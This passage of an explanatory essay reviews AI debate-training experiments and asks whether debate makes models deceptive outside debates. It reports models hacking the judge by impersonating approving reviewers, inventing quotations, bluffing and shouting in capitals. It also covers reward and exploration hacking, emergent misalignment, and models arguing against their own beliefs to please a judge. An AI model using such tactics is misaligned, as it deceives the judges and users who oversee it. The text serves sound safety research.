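Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak but acknowledge that this figure overstates the certainty, because the calculation treats repeated attempts at one problem as independent.

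The larger benefit came after Alice's accuracy peaked. As training went on, her accuracy held up with Bob but fell without him. Developers without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, so they can't tell when to stop training.

To measure the judge's reliability, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It is 1 if the judge accepts every correct solution and rejects every wrong one, and close to 0 if the verdicts have nothing to do with correctness:

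MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of correct and wrong solutions that the judge accepts. FN and TN are the numbers of correct and wrong solutions that it rejects. The coefficient falls whichever debater fools the judge. Suppose, for example, that 75 of 100 solutions are correct:

| | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | MCC |
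|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70 of 75 | 5 of 25 | 0.73 |
| After Alice learns to fool the judge | 74 of 75 | 20 of 25 | 0.34 |
| After Bob learns to fool the judge | 30 of 75 | 1 of 25 | 0.34 |

In the experiment, the coefficient declined steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

When Alice trained alone, she learned to add comments approving her own work, written as if by the judge or an imaginary Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. In one problem, a secretary always types the top letter on a pile, and Alice had to count the possible orders for the afternoon's typing. She answered 128 because she assumed that the ninth letter would come first after lunch, although the secretary might have typed it already or might receive it later. The judge accepted her solution, which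 included the remark "Bob can't find flaws". Over training, the judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

### What the critic learned

With a real Bob in the game, Alice stopped writing such comments, but Bob developed adversarial habits of his own, even under the "Honest Broker" prompt.

He often pointed out steps that Alice really had skipped, which the judge found convincing. He also quibbled about the wording of problems, for instance by asking whether the numbers had to be real or could be complex. Quibbles rarely won him a majority of the eight votes, but he didn't need one because each vote was worth 0.125.

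In one debate, Alice had to find the values of x that make three logarithmic expressions a geometric sequence, and she correctly answered 64 and 1/4. Bob claimed she had made a "single, outcome-changing error" by contradicting herself about sequences that begin with zero. The judge reworked the algebra and rejected the accusation. Bob used the same phrase in another debate, where Alice was wrong because she had based her answer on a value that could never occur. The judge can't tell true critiques from false ones by their tone, so it has to check the mathematics.

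In preliminary runs without word limits, Bob learned to exploit the judge's tendency to favor long critiques, and his critiques grew until he was winning on almost every problem. In a post about the work, Kenton and colleagues add that Alice's accuracy collapsed in these runs, and that Bob used bold type and capital letters and insisted that her solution contained a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. They think designers should expect debate training with current models to produce judge hacking unless something restrains the players. Word limits restored the balance, but a short limit can also prevent Bob from properly explaining a subtle mistake.

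Bob behaved worse with a weaker judge. The researchers turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its visible response to under fifty words, so it could hardly solve the problems itself. Bob then relied mainly on bluffs, routinely inventing quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claiming that she had misread the question. His valid criticisms were mostly about copying mistakes.

A program could have caught the invented quotations by comparing them with Alice's text, as Khan and colleagues' tool did with quotations from stories. Bob would be harder to catch when he said nothing false. In one debate with the weakened judge, Alice's solution was correct and Bob named no mistake in it. He only urged the judge to look carefully at her calculation of a derivative, which he called crucial to her argument. The derivative was right, and the judge sided with Alice after she replied.

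Giving Alice such a reply made the weakened judge more reliable, and she became nearly as accurate as she had been with the normal judge and no reply. But she also learned to use bold type and capitals, and to accuse Bob. Preliminary tests found no benefit from adding a reply with the normal judge, which Bob's critique already kept reliable.

### Debaters with instructions to mislead

Training had overridden Bob's instruction to be honest. Kenton and colleagues also tried the reverse, prompting the debaters to mislead the judge. Alice's prompt told her to hide a subtle mistake that would lead to a wrong final answer. At first she obeyed, though she sometimes gave herself away by writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Later she ignored the instruction, because correct solutions were easier to defend and so earned more reward. Her peak accuracy was about the same as without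 the instruction.

Bob's prompt told him to attack correct solutions and defend wrong ones. With this prompt and the weakened judge, Bob kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training. When Alice is right, the prompt and the reward both encourage him to attack her solution. They conflict only when she is wrong, because the prompt then tells him to help her win. If Alice is right 75% of the time, the reward gives Bob a reason to disobey the prompt in only a quarter of the debates.

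Kenton and colleagues consider this a mild test, since they didn't try to remove a tendency the model had learned in earlier training. Brown, Kirch and colleagues tried this in 2026. They first trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model, to answer multiple-choice questions wrongly on every subject. They then ran self-play debates in which a prompt told both debaters to keep answering health questions wrongly but answer other questions normally. Both debaters could choose their answers and change them between rounds.

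Accuracy on the other subjects recovered almost to the original model's level. Accuracy on health recovered more slowly, and more slowly still when the debates had more rounds. The debaters agreed less often on health than on other subjects, so they weren't colluding to protect wrong answers.

This is probably because improvement on other subjects didn't carry over to health. Only about 14% of the training questions concerned health. When Brown and colleagues raised the share to half, accuracy recovered at the same rate on health as on other subjects. Without the instruction to mislead on health, training on other subjects alone restored accuracy there. A designer therefore can't assume that rewards on common topics will correct a model that has been told to mislead on a rare one.

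### Other rewards for the critic

A designer might instead allow draws, to give Bob a reason to concede. Suppose Bob gets 0.5 for agreeing with Alice. If Alice is right and Bob's best bluff would win two votes in eight, he earns 0.25 by bluffing, so he does better to agree. But if Alice is wrong and exposing her mistake would win only three votes in eight, he earns 0.375 by exposing it, so he again does better to agree, and the false answer stands. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary experiments, allowing draws didn't help.

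They also rewarded Bob for bringing the judge to the true verdict. With six votes for Alice, the rewards compare as follows:

| Alice's solution | Bob's usual reward | Bob's reward for a true verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Wrong | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The rewards differ only when Alice is right, so the designer has to know when she is. Kenton and colleagues used the answer key, which would normally make a debate unnecessary. They kept Alice fixed and trained only Bob, whose reward rose slowly. In another run, they removed the judge and rewarded Bob for correctly saying whether a solution was right. He learned this reasonably well, so the model could learn to recognize correct solutions but had trouble convincing the judge of the truth. The researchers suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too hard to sway.

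The Bob who could recognize correct solutions had trained on the answer key. His success therefore doesn't show that the Bob in the ordinary debates was lying when he attacked correct solutions, because that Bob may not have known they were correct. Kenton and colleagues didn't measure his beliefs. The invented quotations are stronger evidence of lying, because Alice's actual words were in front of him.

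Training a model to be truthful is also slow if the judge penalizes falsehoods unreliably. Brown and colleagues trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, as a critic that initially tended to accept false health claims. It normally received a reward of 1 for a correct verdict on a claim and 0 for a wrong one. When it accepted a false health claim, however, the judge gave it 0 only with probability c and 1 otherwise. Accepting a false health claim therefore earned 1 − c on average, while rejecting it earned 1. With c = 0.1, the critic gained an average of only 0.1 by rejecting the claim.

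With weaker judges, this critic lagged further behind one that started without the habit. Even with c = 1, the critic needed thousands of training steps to go from catching 8% of the false health claims to 74%, and it was still improving when the experiment ended.

### Whether the critic needs training

If an untrained critic were good enough, a designer could train only Alice and never reward the model for misleading the judge as Bob. Kenton and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments with a fixed critic and got no better results than without a critic. They concluded that Alice and Bob need to train together. The research group Arcadia Alignment found otherwise in 2026, using a procedure that imitates training but needs less compute.

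For each problem, a model wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each one, and a weaker judge scored every pair. Arcadia then worked out what would happen if each debater drew several responses at random and used the one that worked best. Suppose we rank N critiques from least damaging (1) to most damaging (N). If the critic draws n times and keeps the most damaging critique it has drawn, the chance that it uses the one with rank r is

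(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

When the procedure draws ten times from 50 critiques, it uses the most damaging one 18% of the time, compared with 2% when it draws once. It selects solutions in the same way, by how well they survive the critiques.

On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's approval alone made them less accurate, and adding a critic prevented this. But selecting more damaging critiques made almost no further difference to accuracy on programming, visual puzzles or formal proofs. The critic had instructions not to concede, so it had to argue falsely against correct solutions even without any selection.

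One of Arcadia's examples shows what such selection can favor. A program used a wrong formula for the average number of steps a random walker takes to visit every point of a star-shaped network. In a weak critique, the critic tested the formula on a star with two tips, where it gives 6, but wrongly calculated that 6 was right and found no other counterexample. The judge still gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. In a stronger critique, the critic tested the same star and calculated that the true answer was 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

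Arcadia treats this as a successful counterexample, but the true answer is 5. The walker's first two steps take it to one tip and back, and it then needs three more on average to reach the other tip. The critic was on the true side, and the formula does fail on that star, but the judge accepted a false calculation as proof. A judge that misses such a mistake might also accept one that makes a correct program look wrong.

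Arcadia's procedure only chooses among critiques the model already writes, one problem at a time, whereas reinforcement learning can gradually develop a trick that works across many problems, such as Bob's capital letters. Arcadia also suggests that a better critic may matter more on harder problems, or after stronger selection of solutions. Its results therefore don't show that a designer can safely leave the critic untrained, and Kenton and colleagues' failed attempts with fixed critics are evidence against leaving it untrained.

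### Better answers alongside a dishonest critic

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a concurrent experiment on easier mathematics problems. That experiment used Qwen3-30B-A3B for both the answerer and the critic, with a weaker judge, and limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. The answerer became more accurate, but the critic learned to make harsh, spurious objections, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. In a version with four turns, the critic learned to agree at first that a solution looked right, then attack it in the last turn, when the answerer could no longer reply.

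Alice can improve under these conditions because she still gains by being right. In the earlier example with 100 solutions, once Bob has learned to fool the judge, the judge accepts 40% of correct solutions and 4% of wrong ones. It gives the right verdict on only 54 solutions, but a correct answer still raises Alice's chance of acceptance by 36 percentage points. If Alice has learned to fool the judge instead, it gives the right verdict on 79 solutions, but she gains only 19 points by being correct. Arcadia notes that a judge can help answers improve without becoming more accurate, as long as its verdicts stay informative on average. If Bob fools the judge into rejecting everything, Alice gains nothing by being right, which may be why her accuracy collapsed in the runs without word limits.

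In their post, Kenton and colleagues accept that Bob may lie and consider the protocol to be working correctly when he does. They compare him to a defense attorney who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts, and they plan to keep only Alice's first answer when the model is in use. By that standard, a run succeeds if her answers are good, however Bob behaves. They were still disappointed that Bob spent so much effort on capital letters and other superficial tricks.

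The model keeps what it learned from writing Bob's critiques even if the critiques are discarded. The training runs that raised Alice's accuracy to 74.7% also rewarded the model for turning the judge against correct solutions, and learning both roles changed the same weights. Separate tests are needed to find out whether the model also misleads people outside debates.

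## Judging whether the trained model is honest

The same model that learned Bob's tricks will later answer ordinary users. It might use those tricks only in debates, or whenever misleading someone would win approval.

Suppose an employer asks the trained model, outside any debate, to summarize Eve's records, and mentions hoping for a short list of candidates. An honest model would report the 14 months of volunteer work, but a model with Bob's habits might list only the 26 months on the résumé. The true side's win rate and Alice's accuracy don't show which summary the trained model would write.

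### Keeping only the opening answer

One reply is that if the model gives only Alice's opening answer, users never see Bob's arguments. Accuracy then matters most, and training rewarded Alice for being right.

This assumes Alice answers the same way when no debate will follow, even though in training an opponent was always ready to attack a false answer. A designer can test the assumption by asking her the same questions with and without signs that a debate is coming, and comparing how accurate her answers are.

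The reply also covers less of what the model does as people use it for more tasks. If the employer asks why Eve qualifies, the model has to explain its answer, and rewarding correct answers may not have made its explanations honest. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a model in their mathematics experiments could reach a right answer through flawed reasoning. Irving and colleagues also suggest that a trained model could simulate debates to strengthen its answers, which would bring back Bob's role.

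### Comparing debate with other training

Another reply is that any reinforcement learning with a fallible judge can reward deception. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports how often a model made a positive claim that its information didn't support, before and after training on human feedback:

| What the model had been told | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the feature in question | 20.9% | 84.5% |
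| That the feature was negative | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The second row shows behavior closer to lying than the first, because the model had information that contradicted its claim, whereas in the first row it didn't know whether its claim was true. Neither increase involved a debate.

Kenton and colleagues' baseline run supports the same conclusion, since Alice learned to impersonate an approving judge when she trained alone. If we compared a debate-trained model only with the original model, we would therefore blame debate for habits that a model can learn from the judge's errors without debating. A fairer comparison is with a model trained on the same problems and with the same judge, but without a critic.

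Adding Bob stopped Alice's impersonations but rewarded Bob for misleading the judge whenever Alice was right. Debate training might therefore make a model more honest when it answers questions but less honest when it reviews someone else's work.

### Whether an assigned argument is a lie

A third defense is that Bob is playing a part. If everyone knows that he must argue for "no", the judge learns nothing about his beliefs when he says that Eve doesn't qualify, just as a defense attorney's plea doesn't reveal the attorney's opinion of the client.

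This isn't a complete defense on the traditional definition of lying, because Bob says something he believes is false and wants the judge to believe it, even if the judge knows why he is saying it. The defense is also weaker for evidence than for conclusions. A judge who knows Bob's role can discount his view of Eve, but can't discount an invented log entry without checking the logs. Similarly, courts let attorneys argue for a guilty client but not fabricate documents.

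The defense works only if the judge and the model both understand the role. Under Kenton and colleagues' "Honest Broker" prompt, Bob was supposed to confirm correct solutions, so he broke the rules of his role when he attacked one. A designer could test the judge's understanding by asking it to predict what Bob would have said if Alice had been right. A judge that understands Bob's incentives should expect him to attack whether Alice is right or wrong.

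To test the model, the designer could ask it for the same critique twice, saying once that the reader knows the critic has to object and once that the reader believes the critic is an impartial reviewer. If the model misleads only as part of an agreed game, it should not mislead in the second case, because the reader hasn't agreed to play. If it invents quotations in both cases, the critic's role doesn't explain them.

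Each statement also needs separate labels for the speaker's role and for whether the statement is true. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which tests methods for detecting deception from a model's internal activity, labels statements this way in the party game Werewolf, where a few players, the werewolves, hide their identity from the rest. For both honest and deceptive roles, its Werewolf data contain 1,673 statements with a falsehood and 1,673 without. A detector that flagged everything the werewolves said would be detecting their role rather than their lies. In a debate, the same labels would separate Bob's true remark about the 26 months from his denial that the logs exist.

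### False answers and disbelieved answers

Most debate experiments label a debater by whether its answer is correct. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, instead looked at whether the debater believed its answer. They used questions without an agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should keep working on an invention that the military will probably use for mass destruction.

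The researchers measured the beliefs of four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) before any debates. Each model answered each question five times, and its most common answer counted as its belief. The researchers then reworded the questions and dropped every scenario on which any model changed its answer, which left 145 of 300.

In the debates, each side spoke three times, with about 200 words per turn, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the winner. Every model argued both for and against its own belief. When both sides spoke simultaneously, the models' overall ratings, on the scale used in chess, were:

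| Debater | Rating |
|---|---|
| o3 | +110.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +12.9 |
| GPT-4o | −35.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −88.3 |

All four models had higher ratings when they defended what they believed. In debates where the sides took turns, Claude did about as well as o3 when both argued for their beliefs, although Claude's overall rating was about 100 points lower.

The researchers then had GPT-5-chat compare individual arguments without telling it which ones the debater believed. It compared 1,740 pairs, three for each model and scenario. GPT-5-chat tended to rate the arguments against the debater's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence, and all three preferences were statistically significant (p < 0.0001). It also rated them as somewhat more aggressive, choosing them as the less attacking argument in 46.4% of pairs.

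Carro and colleagues conclude that the win rates support the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They suggest the quality ratings may reflect the effort of lying, which leads people to tell more elaborate stories, but they don't know whether this applies to models.

The judge's own opinions could explain both results more simply. In simultaneous debates, the judge chose the same side of a question 84.5% of the time on average, whichever debater argued for it. Carro and colleagues infer that its opinions influenced many verdicts. If the judge and the debaters mostly held the same opinions, debaters would win more often when defending their beliefs because the judge already agreed, and a better argument for the other side could lose. So the experiment doesn't show that the judge can tell from a debater's arguments that it is insincere. It also involved no training, which might remove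 any disadvantage insincere debaters had.

Before some debates, the researchers also described a judge whose views conflicted with a model's belief and asked the model which side it wanted to defend. The models often switched to the side the judge would prefer, but they rarely switched when they knew nothing about the judge. So even when debaters choose their own sides, a model may argue against its belief if its goal is to persuade.

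The difference between false and disbelieved answers also affects how often self-play rewards insincerity. Suppose Alice is right in 75 of 100 debates, but Bob would agree with her in 90 if asked privately, because he shares her weights and makes many of the same mistakes. He argues for the false side in 75 debates but against his own belief in 90. In at least 15 of those 90, Alice is wrong and Bob mistakenly believes she is right, so he argues insincerely for the true side, and training rewards him if he wins.

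### The 2025 safety case

The outline by Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tries to get from debate training to a safe system without first settling what the model values. It concerns an agent that does AI research in a data center with no outside connection. The agent might work for 12 hours, after which it sends back a paper and the developers reset the data center. The developers would have to defend four claims:

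1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At such an equilibrium, the model makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a fixed limit while the agent works.
4. An agent with that error rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The debate rules must make both debaters honest at equilibrium, which Buhl and colleagues take to mean that no dishonest answer would earn more than an honest one. A dishonest answer could still earn as much, so Bob might lie in debates that he loses whatever he says. The theorem for prover-estimator debate, the protocol they had in mind, doesn't guarantee honesty from both debaters either.

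A problem for the first claim is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training can't reinforce it. Suppose Alice and Bob both know of a log entry that would settle a question, but neither ever quotes it. Their rewards may level off as if they had reached an equilibrium, although both could play better. The developers therefore need evidence that the model isn't holding back good strategies, and Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to get such evidence reliably.

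One of their ideas is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, they would take this as evidence that she wasn't holding back. But if Bob is the same model and is also holding back, her reward might stay high for that reason.

A commenter on the version that UK AISI posted to a forum objected that a general solution would be nearly as hard as aligning the model. The developers would have to be sure that the model would reveal any checkable information it had, even an arbitrary password that they could never find by trial and error. The commenter thought that handling some cases, at some levels of ability, was much more feasible.

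The fourth claim depends on how errors are distributed. An agent with an average error rate of 1% makes about ten mistakes per 1,000 actions, but it could still sabotage a paper even if that takes 50. Over 100 runs of 1,000 actions, the same average allows 1,000 mistakes, and they could all fall in one run. Continued training is supposed to catch a series of bad actions before it does much damage, so Buhl and colleagues limit the argument to settings where a few errors can't do much harm.

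They also plan to debate the finished paper several times and use it only if it passes every time. They warn that this could still miss statements that are true but subtly misleading, like Bob's remark about the résumé. Debating the agent's individual actions would reduce the risk, but they expect other methods may be needed too.

Buhl and colleagues write in their second footnote that the argument "does guarantee robustness to distribution shifts or internalisation of certain values", but the word "not" is almost certainly missing after "does", both there and in the forum version. They go on to say that stronger evidence about exploration "might" make guarantees of robustness possible, which would make little sense if the argument already provided them. The need for continued training also implies that the model's good behavior may not last without it.

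Apart from the footnote, they think the model will give mostly correct answers as long as training continues and the assumptions hold. They also think a proven limit on errors would be a reason to take seriously the idea that the model shares its developers' intentions. But they list the step from honest answers to aligned actions as an open problem, and they don't consider the whole argument strong with current techniques.

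### Whether misleading spreads beyond the role

Research on other kinds of training shows that teaching a model one narrow bad behavior can make it misbehave in other areas too, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier finding that models trained to write insecure code without telling the user also began to lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice.

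According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues found in 2025 that reward hacking can have a similar effect in a realistic reinforcement learning setup at Anthropic. After the models had learned to cheat, further safety training removed the resulting misbehavior from tests that resembled ordinary chats, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent.

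Inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that the bad behavior is expected, reduces the spread. Tan and colleagues, in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), trained models on three narrow sets of bad examples with the added instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The models still learned the narrow behavior, but when tested without the instruction, they showed almost none of the broader misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues report that the method reduced misalignment by 75–90% in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiments.

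Wichers and colleagues, in another 2025 paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, describe the effect with a simple model. If training under an instruction changes a trait by some amount, then the change without the instruction is roughly

change outside = k × change inside,

where k is 1 if the lesson carries over completely and usually lies between 0 and 1. Suppose debate training makes the model mislead 50 percentage points more often as Bob. With k = 0.1, it would mislead 5 points more often elsewhere.

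A low k also means that good habits carry over less. Suppose the model learns to mislead 10 points less often as Alice. If k is also 0.1 for her role, the model misleads ordinary users only 1 point less often as a result, which doesn't make up for the 5-point increase from Bob's role. If k is 0.6 for Alice's role, the reduction is 6 points and outweighs the increase. A designer therefore wants Alice's prompt to resemble ordinary use and Bob's to differ clearly from it.

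Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation can hide misbehavior without removing it. In their experiment closest to debate, they trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions with confident falsehoods, under an instruction that assigned this task. They then asked it unrelated questions. With that instruction present, 11.6% of its answers were misaligned when it had trained on falsehoods it had written itself, and 21.6% when another model had written them. The model trained on its own falsehoods gave no misaligned answers under a similar harmless instruction, or under one telling it to answer trivia correctly.

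In another experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained to take on a Hitler persona when given the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Some of the resulting models also took on the persona when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters". A designer therefore can't assume that telling a debate-trained model "You are not in a debate" will make it behave as if it had never been trained to debate.

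Bob trains on arguments he wrote himself and reasons before speaking, both of which reduced the problem in these experiments. In a test with DeepSeek-V3.1, including the reasoning in the training examples lowered the share of misaligned answers under the training instruction from 6.3% to 3.1%. But Dubiński and colleagues used small-scale supervised training, in which a model imitates examples, so their results may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

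These findings also suggest that the "Honest Broker" prompt may be a poor choice, because it doesn't present Bob's attacks as an assigned task. Kenton and colleagues' other prompt, which instructed Bob to present the strongest evidence against Alice, comes closer to doing so and might have a different effect outside debates.

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested whether debate training changes how honest a model is outside debates. Kenton and colleagues leave the effect of debate on deception to future work.

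### An experiment that would test it

Mathematics problems suit the training because an answer key makes it possible to train a comparison model without a false side. For the test questions, the designer could use records like Eve's, so that a program can check quotations. The experiment would go as follows:

1. Ask the original model each test question several times in neutral words, then reword it and ask again. Keep the questions that it answers consistently, and treat those answers as its beliefs.
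2. Train one copy through debate, with a critic who must oppose Alice's answer.
3. Train a second copy with the same problems, judge and amount of training, but use the answer key to reward the critic for correctly saying whether Alice is right.
4. Train a third copy as Alice alone, with the judge and no critic.
5. Measure the beliefs of all three copies again, since training may have changed them.
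6. Ask every model the same questions in and out of role, and compare its statements with its beliefs and the records.

Some of the out-of-role questions should resemble Bob's task. The designer might ask for an opinion on Eve, a review of a colleague's memo recommending her, and, as one step in a longer hiring task, a summary of her file. Some requests should make a false answer tempting, for instance by mentioning that the manager has already decided against her. Others should use the wording of the debate prompts or state that there is no debate. The designer should score lies, invented quotations and misleading omissions separately, because a model could stop lying and still leave out the 14 months.

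Suppose the shares of misleading responses were as follows (the figures are invented):

| Task | Original model | Debate | No false side | Alice alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguing as Bob | 30% | 70% | 12% | 32% |
| Reviewing a colleague's memo | 6% | 14% | 5% | 7% |
| Answering an ordinary question | 4% | 3% | 3% | 9% |

In this example, the misleading behavior has spread from Bob's role to a similar task but not to ordinary questions, where debate training did better than training with the judge alone. Comparison with the second copy shows how much of the increase in misleading behavior in the reviews comes from having a false side rather than from simply training a critic.

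At a 5% significance level, an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 14% and 5% requires about 160 independent questions per model, while a difference between 4% and 3% requires about 5,300. The designer should also repeat each kind of training several times, because results can vary between runs. In Dubiński and colleagues' persona experiment, one harmless prompt had no effect on some of the trained models but made others identify as Hitler up to 90% of the time.

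An automatic lie detector could help with the scoring but shouldn't replace the comparison with beliefs and records. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog cites earlier work in which detectors that learned to recognize some types of lie failed on others. A detector trained on Bob's arguments might therefore miss lies in ordinary conversation, which are the most important ones to find in this experiment.
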